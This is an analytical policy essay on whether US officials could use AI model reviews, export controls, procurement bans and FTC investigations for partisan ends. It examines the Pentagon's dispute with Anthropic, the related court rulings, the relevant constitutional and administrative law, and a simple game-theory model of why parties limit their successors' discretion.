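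In the summer of 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Public Citizen, a consumer group that often opposes Trump, and others asked the budget office to bar Grok from government use, partly because of the new order. In September the government's central purchasing agency instead made a deal to offer Grok to every federal agency. The deal looks lenient towards xAI, and Musk had spent more than anyone else to elect Trump. But in its first months the order did not shut out Anthropic, which had publicly opposed a ban on state AI laws that Trump supported. The purchasing agency had made an agreement with Anthropic in August.

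Agencies would be using AI oversight for partisan ends if they rejected one developer's model for a slant they accepted in another's. Researchers can compare the models' public versions, but agencies sometimes use special versions and do not normally publish their assessments of competing products.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its model Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that the law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

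On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

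Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both announcements. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she asked whether officials would have taken the same action if the company had not criticised them. That is close to asking how they would have treated a friendlier company, and she found several reasons to think they would have acted differently:

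- The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the two restrictions for years. It had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.
- Anthropic could not reach into a deployed model to change it or switch it off. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
- On 4 March, two days after describing the company as a threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
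- In April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

Lin also found that the supply-chain law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors cut all ties with the company. The Justice Department had already retreated from that demand, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

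The evidence about motive is strong but not entirely one-sided. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he demanded new contract terms rather than silence. That fits an official using a severe threat to win a negotiation. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, and wanting better terms does not explain why the president called the company left-wing or why Michael's memo complained about its public relations. Officials most likely wanted the terms and were also angry about the criticism.

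The appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a parallel case. Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under a second procurement law, and the company had to challenge that exclusion there. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the company's free-speech claim.

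Trump nominated both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, to the court while they were working in his first administration. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, so the judges did not simply divide by party (Ars Technica, *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech*, 2026). She wrote that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

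At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason for caution about any language model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Claude. The contract dispute is a better reason, because a commander might sensibly avoid a supplier that disagrees with him about how he may use its product. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. An article in Just Security similarly distinguishes an operational judgement about Claude, to which courts should usually defer, from a sanction for public advocacy.

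The case that the government acted for partisan ends is therefore strongest for Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to drive away Anthropic's other customers, since neither was necessary to keep Claude out of weapons systems. The case is weaker for the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude.

Neither court's ruling is necessarily final. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided the parallel case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

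Much of the evidence is public only because Anthropic sued. The company saw the documents behind Hegseth's formal decision only after it had gone to court. OpenAI announced its own contract with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his employees that the contract's safety provisions were "safety theater" and that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. OpenAI's full contract would be useful further evidence. If it contained limits like Anthropic's, it would be hard to believe that those limits alone had made Anthropic a security risk.

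This history makes hostility a more plausible motive for the June export controls, but it does not prove that hostility drove the decision, which a different department made. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands to each company are about 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

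The FTC had an ordinary reason to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies advertise their products as safe, and both had faced public scrutiny over recent incidents. A company that misleads customers about safety may be breaking the law whatever its politics. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

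Suspicion grew on 26 October, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned those investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm the warning. But an FTC spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had also received demands, without naming them. If OpenAI's executives were among them, Anthropic and OpenAI may have been treated much the same.

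The timing is weak evidence as well. An agency that wanted to harm the share sale might have chosen that day, but a company preparing a large sale has important dates for months, so the timing could be a coincidence. The FTC's internal schedule, which is not public, would show when staff planned to take testimony and whether anyone at the White House asked them to hurry. Anthropic could make some of the record public by formally asking the commission to limit or withdraw a demand, since the FTC normally publishes such requests.

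The FTC's history gives both parties grounds for distrust. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the agency's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, because she thought it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Under Biden, House Republicans accused the FTC of harassing Twitter after Musk bought it. They counted more than 350 requests for information in about three months, including one for the names of journalists to whom Musk had given access to company records. The FTC said it was enforcing a privacy settlement that Twitter had signed before Musk took over, and in November 2023 a judge refused to release the company from it. The FTC had a legitimate reason to watch Twitter closely, but the request for journalists' names was hard to justify on privacy grounds alone.

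An investigation can also influence a company without ending in a penalty. Anthropic told investors that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. If the FTC asks for such changes, what it asks for will be better evidence of its motive than the subpoenas are. Consumer protection would explain a demand for accurate safety claims, but not one for different answers about the president.

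### The testing centre and the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had a troubled year even before its staff began answering to the White House. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results.

In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a Commerce Department official, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems. The November account of informal reporting to the White House came from two former officials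 who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement that ABC News carried, it said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

Coordination is a believable reason, given the confusion in June over whose approval a developer needed. CAISSI is part of the executive branch, so the president's staff may direct much of its work. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties with the White House could bring the small centre more attention and money.

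Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings. In the report, they were partly concerned that officials would soften the findings to please the technology industry. That would be industry capture rather than partisan use, but the same arrangement would make either easier, because an official who sees the results early could protect every developer or only the president's friends.

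There is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has changed a test result for political reasons. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out, because they cannot compare what the testers wrote with what developers or the president's advisers were told. The Commerce Department's inspector general could make that comparison if the centre has kept its drafts.

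## Could the courts stop partisan use?

An inspector general could reveal that officials had altered a test result, but could not order them to stop holding up a model. A federal judge could make them stop, using rules that come mostly from disputes over steel mills, films, newspaper boxes and insurance. Those rules work much better when officials have issued a written order than when they have only dropped a hint or delayed without explanation.

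### What can officials do without a new law?

The leading case on the limits of executive orders is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who banned a model's launch by executive order alone would probably lose for the same reason.

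Order 14409 avoids the question of legal authority because it only invites developers to take part, so a developer that waits for the reviewers has no command to challenge. The question arises when an official uses some other law to stop the model, and recent decisions favour developers in such cases. West Virginia v. EPA (2022) requires an agency to show that Congress clearly authorised it to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) requires judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

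*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that no existing agency can require approval for frontier models. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests. Mark and Scher think the act is a weak basis for restricting models, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of critical goods.

The June controls on Fable and Mythos rested on export law, so their legality depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that it does. A foreign user receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has said that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia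 and China, but his letter covered foreigners from every country.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's position at least plausible, because an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might be controlled information. But that theory supports controlling particular dangerous answers better than it supports banning the whole model.

### Is a model speech?

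The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block speech in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Officials could rarely meet that standard with a model's test score.

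It is unclear how much of a model the First Amendment covers. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They think it probably does not protect the weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody reads. The nearest precedent is Bernstein v. Department of Justice, where an appeals court held in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because officials had too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

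In court, the reason for delaying a model may matter more than what a model is. If officials delay a model until its answers no longer contradict the president's account of an election, they are regulating opinion. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show are expressive, and that the government may not override them to correct what it sees as bias. A developer's choices about how its model answers political questions look similar, though the Court did not rule on chatbots.

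Officials would have only a little more legal freedom if they used a contract. The government can decide what its own AI tools say. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups that took federal money for AIDS work adopt its views on prostitution as their own. A contract that dictated a model's answers to other customers would have the same legal weakness.

If officials instead hold back a model because it can hack into power stations, they are regulating what a product does. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. About 170 million Americans used the app to speak and listen, but the justices gave considerable weight to the government's security reasons. An official with a partisan motive would therefore have reason to cite cybersecurity.

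The Supreme Court has two rules for licensing schemes that could help developers even when nobody can prove a partisan motive. The first comes from Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because the review procedure was unfair. It held that a censor must decide within a brief, fixed period and then either allow the film or go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. The court must also rule promptly. At present, an AI developer has to wait for the government's review to finish unless it sues. If the Freedman rule applied, officials who wanted more time with a model would have to persuade a judge.

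The other rule comes from Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co. (1988). A city in Ohio let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper boxes on public property, on any terms he considered "necessary and reasonable". A newspaper challenged the ordinance without applying for a permit, and won by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that without clear standards, nobody could tell whether a mayor had refused a permit because of traffic or because of an editorial, and that newspapers might soften their coverage to keep his favor. A developer that could use this rule would have to prove only that the reviewers' instructions left room for bias, not that the reviewers were biased.

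But both rules concern the licensing of expression. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit system, such as one for events in parks, needs adequate standards but not Freedman's deadlines. The government would argue that a hacking test is content-neutral too.

### Would a licensing law be constitutional?

Mark and Scher conclude that a law requiring approval for AI models could survive in court if Congress passes it and includes safeguards like Freedman's: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. If judges considered the safety tests content-neutral, the government would only have to show that they were substantially related to an important interest. If the tests judged text, such as instructions for making a bioweapon, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

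They think the government could meet that higher standard. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

Mark and Scher write that due process would normally entitle a company to a hearing before it lost a licence, but that officials can act first in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food. A company that officials had singled out could also cite Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), in which a village demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue for unequal treatment. Mark and Scher think an AI developer would be highly unlikely to win this way, because regulators could usually give some rational reason for the difference.

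Mark and Scher want to restrict dangerous models, so they treat lawsuits mainly as a risk to good policy. They would have Congress exempt AI rules from public comment because they consider the ordinary process too slow. Approval for a single form that collects information from companies can take 208 days. Someone worried about partisan use might prefer the slower process, because public comment would give a company the chance to object to a threshold that officials had aimed at it. Mark and Scher would also exempt the rules from review by the White House budget office, and this exemption might reduce political influence.

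Their finding that no agency has the necessary power is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the Commerce Department still acted against Fable and Mythos nine months after they published it.

### When does a hint become coercion?

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. It could not ban anything, so it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor withdrew the books, and four publishers sued. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the commission had set out to suppress the books and succeeded, regardless of what it called its requests.

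The Court applied the same rule in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). The association said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately offered to overlook an insurer's offences if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the association could sue. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

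Jeffrey Kessler's remark that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" against developers who ignored the June order would score highly on most of those points. But the rule protects speech, so that would not be enough to show a violation. Officials break the rule if they use threats to get a developer to make its model more favorable to the president or drop a customer whose politics they dislike, but probably not if they use threats to get a cybersecurity test.

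Bantam Books also lets people sue when the company that received the threat stays silent. A campaign group that lost access to a model could sue if it found out why, but it would need to connect its loss to a particular official, which the plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri failed to do. Even if the group won, the official might not have to pay damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

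### What if officials give poor reasons, or none?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that the evidence contradicts. A court can also set aside a decision if the official reason for it is a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the agency's own records suggested that the official reason, enforcing voting rights, was contrived.

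The act also lets a judge order an agency to do something it has unreasonably delayed. In Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that the law requires the agency to take. No law requires reviewers to finish reviewing a frontier model, so a judge could not order them to finish a voluntary review.

Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. *Administrative procedure*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets Commerce issue export rules without inviting comments and bars companies from using the act's provisions on court review. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under the previous export statute as "final and unreviewable".

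A company can still argue that officials went wholly beyond their powers, but such a claim is hard to win, as Judge Gregory Katsas explained in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on a list that restricted exports to it, accusing it of using forced labour. The company argued that the statute's section on such lists mentioned weapons and terrorism but not human rights. It lost because another clause let the secretary take any other necessary action. Katsas wrote that a challenger must show that officials broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and that courts owe officials extra deference on national security. He repeated an older description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a phrase the Supreme Court also used in 2025.

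Katsas also doubted that a department exceeds its powers in this sense merely by breaking its own regulations. This weakens developers' legal position. Many of the best arguments about Fable come from the department's regulations on what counts as an export, so Anthropic might have lost even if it had been right about all of them.

The chance of judicial review therefore depends on which law the officials use. When the drone maker DJI challenged its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, it could argue that the evidence was thin and the explanation inadequate. An appeals court considered those arguments and partly reversed a ruling against the company. By contrast, *Out of Control*, an article in a University of Chicago law journal, says that export law has grown into "commerce regulation without judicial review or checks and balances".

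The exemption does not mention the Constitution, and since Webster v. Doe (1988) courts have assumed that Congress means to allow constitutional claims unless it clearly says otherwise. A developer could therefore argue that an export control punished it for its speech. It would have to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the control, and the government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the control anyway. Rozenshtein notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the June controls as vindication of his break with Anthropic. To use that as evidence, Anthropic would have to connect Hegseth's feelings to Lutnick's decision.

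### What can a judge do with secret evidence?

If the reason for a delay is classified, government lawyers can show it to the judge in private. The company may not be able to read it, so it might be unable to point out that a weaker model has the same flaw. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Almost two years after the order, an appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

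Unlike outsiders, a judge can read other companies' test scores in private and ask why officials cleared a similar model on time. She will be much more willing to compare dates and scores than to decide how dangerous a hacking tool is, so a developer's best secret evidence would be the review file of a company friendlier to the administration.

### One lawsuit against the calendar

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 March 2029. That morning the commerce secretary bars the company from launching it without an export licence, citing a classified finding. The table shows timelines for two possible lawsuits, with intervals taken from real cases.

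| Stage | Fast lawsuit | Slow lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| The company sues | 10 March 2029 | 10 April 2029, after talks fail |
| A judge rules on a preliminary injunction | 27 March | 10 July |
| An appeals court rules | Mid-September | Late March 2030 |
| Total time since the planned launch | 6½ months | Nearly 13 months |

In the fast lawsuit, the first ruling takes 17 days, as long as Anthropic waited in its California case against the Pentagon, filed on 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley. The appeal takes about five and a half months, like the one in Washington after judges refused Anthropic interim relief. In the slow lawsuit, the first ruling takes three months, as long as ABC waited for its injunction, and the appeal takes eight and a half months, like the one in Changji.

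Developers release new models about every three months, so this example assumes that the model has three months at the frontier. Even the fast lawsuit takes up 26 days of that time. At the $20 million a day assumed in the earlier example, that costs the company $520 million. In the slow lawsuit, all three months pass before any judge rules.

Courts are unlikely to act quickly when the government's grounds are classified. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. In California, Judge Lin could rely on public posts by Trump and Hegseth. In Washington, the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. A judge who is unsure about a secret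 threat has the same reason to leave the model's status unchanged.

Courts can move quickly. The Pentagon Papers case took 15 days from the government's first lawsuit to the Supreme Court's decision. But the government needed a court order to stop publication in that case, so it would lose if it failed to convince the judges. An export-control letter takes effect without a court order, so the model stays off the market while the case is heard.

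Winning in court may also help a company less than it would seem. A court that finds a decision unlawful often sends it back to the agency, which can then look for better reasons for the same decision. The FDA kept an age limit on Plan B for four years after a judge first told it to reconsider. The company usually cannot recover its lost profits from the government.

Officials can also end a lawsuit by withdrawing the measure it challenges. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable in its product, sued on 23 June to have the June controls cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls seven days later. Courts normally dismiss a request to cancel a rule that no longer exists. They make an exception when officials might do the same thing again, as the Supreme Court did in 2024 for a man whom the FBI had taken off the no-fly list while he was suing. Lutnick reserved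 the right to reimpose the controls, so Legion could argue that its case should continue.

### Why might a developer not sue?

Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, did not sue the Commerce Department over Fable. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company chose to work with the government instead. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks, about as quickly as it could have through a lawsuit at best.

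Anthropic had less to lose by suing in the Pentagon dispute than in the June one. When it sued the Pentagon, the president had already ordered every agency to drop its products, whereas in June it still needed Commerce to lift the controls. A developer that sells to the government also risks losing contracts with departments that had no part in the dispute. Retaliation for the lawsuit would be unlawful too, but the company would have to prove it in another lawsuit.

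A company that sued over a safety review would also have to argue in public about how easily people could misuse its product, perhaps while selling shares. Its competitors would benefit from any new limit on the government without paying for the case, and could win its customers while the case went on. If the company lost, the government would have a precedent for a power that had been in doubt. A company on good terms with the White House may prefer things as they are. Just Security suggests that big companies with access can gain more by influencing how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive regulation.

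Even law firms may settle with an administration rather than challenge it in court. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several large firms, cutting off their access to government buildings and threatening their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and all four won in the district court. Nine others made deals with the White House, promising a combined $940 million in free legal work. They could judge the orders' legality as well as anyone, so they probably settled because they feared losing clients during a court case.

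### Which abuses would reach a judge?

The prospects below assume that the developer is willing to sue.

| Abuse | Best claim | Main obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written demand for different political answers | Censorship | Few, if the company has the document | Good |
| Open punishment of a critic | Retaliation for speech | A security reason that would have justified the same step | Fair to good |
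| Export-control letter with weak reasons | Lack of authority | The exemption and deference | Poor |
| Private threat | Coercion under Bantam Books and Vullo | Proving what the official said and wanted | Poor without a record |
| Slow handling | Unreasonable delay | No deadline to enforce | Very poor |
| Leniency towards an ally's model | Possibly unfair competition | Competitors do not know about it | Almost none |

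A judge needs a decision to review and some evidence of the reason for it. Officials produce both when they write down a condition or boast about punishing an enemy, but if they just delay a review, the judge has neither. A statutory deadline would help with delays, because a missed deadline is easy to prove and a court can enforce the deadline without asking about motives.

Officials can also learn what to avoid from rulings against the government. After reading the opinions in the ABC and Anthropic cases, a later administration could say nothing in public and have a reviewer ask for another test.

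## Does a review power outlast the government that created it?

A later administration would inherit the review and the court rulings about it. A new president could remove the limits on the review in a day by signing an order that deletes clause 3(c), which disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government's capacity to review models would take longer to undo. In the text printed in the Federal Register, Trump told officials to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmark, so by January 2029 they may have had more than two years' practice with it. If the next president revoked the whole order, the NSA would still have the tests and the people who know how to run them. Developers would still have their access agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which predate the order. They would also have employees assigned to work with government testers, and launch schedules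 that leave time for a review.

Companies may also keep asking for approval after officials stop requiring it. Suppose a new president abolishes the review but says nothing about export controls. A developer that waited for approval of its last ten models cannot be sure that it is safe to launch the eleventh without it. Asking officials first takes little effort, so the developer may continue to do so.

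None of this capacity is permanent. Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, testers leave for better-paid jobs, and a president could stop funding the work. But neglect would take months or years to erode the capacity, much longer than it takes to delete a clause with a signature.

### What survived the end of Biden's AI order

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The next day, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) described this as a reversal of Biden's infrastructure for testing frontier models. Later that week, Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) that had his advisers review every policy, rule and other action officials had taken under Biden's order.

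The compulsory part of Biden's policy, developers' duty to report safety tests, did lapse, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made such reports routine, but Biden left office before officials finished it. A finished rule would have taken Trump longer to repeal.

The testing centre survived the order's revocation. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had about 30 employees and a doubtful future. But The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* pointed out that Biden's officials had set it up separately from the order, with its own legal foundation. Seventeen months after the revocation, the same office, under a new name, was testing GPT-5.6 while OpenAI waited to launch it.

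Other parts of the policy lasted for a while or changed form. The White House budget office's guidance on how agencies buy and use AI stayed in place until Trump's officials replaced it in April 2025. NIST kept working on its framework for managing AI risks. The advocacy group ARI expected a pilot programme that gave researchers computing power to continue even though the order that created it had been revoked. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says that Trump left two of Biden's January 2025 orders in place. He revoked one of them, on data centres, that July.

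The duty on companies therefore disappeared at once, while most of the government's own capacity remained. This is only one case, and it does not directly test what would happen to clause 3(c), because the part that lapsed burdened developers, whereas clause 3(c) limits officials. Lutnick could also have closed the centre, but he found uses for it. A successor who dislikes the present review might likewise find its tools useful.

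### Why do politicians tie their successors' hands?

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in essays published from 1989 to 1991 that groups in power design agencies with their own defeat in mind. He reasoned that such a group can build whatever agency it likes, but it "does not own what it creates" (quoted in De Figueiredo 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*), because its opponents may win the next election and take the agency over. A group that expects to lose therefore writes detailed laws, leaves officials little discretion, relies on professionals who will defend their autonomy, and gives the courts a larger role. These choices make the agency work less well, but the group accepts that because they also make it harder for opponents to redirect the agency.

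Such protection is called insulation, and it depends on laws being hard to change. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why lawmakers cannot rely on correcting an agency after it misbehaves. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a law that lets officials test models only for hacking ability, and officials later start testing political answers too. If the president prefers the new practice, he can veto a bill to restore the original limit. Either house can also block the bill if it prefers the new practice.

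Lawmakers who foresee that later officials may use a power differently put procedures into the original law. If officials must announce a change, take comments and publish their evidence, people the change would hurt have time to organise before the new practice is settled. McCubbins and his co-authors expect lawmakers to "stack the deck" by giving the groups they favour a strong position in the agency's procedures. Those groups then defend the deal behind the law, so Congress doesn't have to watch the agency closely.

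Presidents have less reason to want such procedures, because they can change an agency's policy by firing its head or signing an order. They can also create agencies alone when Congress will not, and Howell and Lewis (2002) found that they often do. The review of AI models began this way, with an order that Trump could write without bargaining with Congress.

Procedures do not always favour the people lawmakers intended. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of how much Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. During public comment, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. In AI review, public comment might similarly give the most influence to developers with large legal departments.

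The best example of politicians binding their successors is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In 1940 Congress passed a bill to restrain agencies, but President Roosevelt vetoed it. Supporters of his New Deal programmes saw no reason to restrict agencies that their own president ran. Six years later many of them supported the Act, which was similar to the vetoed bill, and it passed without a recorded vote.

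*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing as McNollgast, 1999) attributes the change mainly to Democrats' fear of losing the presidency. Roosevelt had died, his successor Harry Truman looked weak, and a Republican seemed likely to win in 1948. Democrats also trusted the courts more because Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices. Republicans would have preferred stricter controls but accepted the compromise.

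Many legal scholars explain the act less politically, saying it mostly wrote down what courts already required. That helps explain the act's contents, but not why its former opponents came to support it when they did. Truman won in 1948, so the defeat the Democrats had protected themselves against did not come until 1952.

### When would a party give up discretion?

A small model shows when a party should make the Democrats' choice. Suppose a party can either leave officials free to decide which AI models come out or bind them with strict rules. It has a probability *p* of keeping the presidency. Discretion is worth a gain of *b* to the party when it is in office and a loss of *c* when its rival is. Strict rules are worth zero in both cases. The expected value of discretion is then *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, so the party prefers discretion only if:

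*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 2, the threshold is two thirds. A party with an even chance of winning expects to lose 0.5 from discretion (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) and should choose rules. A party with an 80% chance expects to gain 0.4 and should keep its discretion.

The rival wins with probability 1 − *p*. If it has the same gains and losses, both parties prefer rules whenever *p* is between one third and two thirds. Close elections produce this agreement only if both parties fear a rival's abuse more than they value their own freedom of action. If the gain were 2 and the loss 1, the threshold would fall to one third, and both parties would prefer discretion in that same range.

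The model leaves out several things that make limits harder to get:

- **The party may already be in office.** A sitting president gets *b* now for certain, while the next term is a gamble that he may care less about. With a gain of 1, a loss of 2 and even odds, discretion is worth 1 now and −0.5 next term, so he keeps it. If he gives the next term less than half the weight of this one, he keeps it even when his party is sure to lose. Trump, who can't be elected again, may have a short horizon of this kind.
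- **Politicians may be overconfident.** A party that has an even chance but believes it has a 75% chance expects to gain 0.25 from discretion. Its true expectation is a loss of 0.5.
- **A president and Congress may want different things.** The president makes the decisions, so members of Congress from his own party may gain little from his discretion. If they gain only 0.25 and still stand to lose 2, they should prefer rules unless their party has an 89% chance of keeping the presidency. But he can veto the rules.

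The model also assumes that rules hold once Congress has written them, and it assigns no value to safety. Officials with discretion can respond to a danger nobody foresaw, which benefits both parties. A party that values this enough might accept discretion even for a rival it distrusts.

Parties also face each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other's abuses. De Figueiredo models this as a game in which two groups compete for power each term, and the winner decides whether to overturn the loser's programme. A group gets a payoff of 1 if only its own programme is in place, 0 if only its rival's is, and some value β between 0 and 1 if both are. If one group overturns the other's programme, the other retaliates whenever it is in power from then on.

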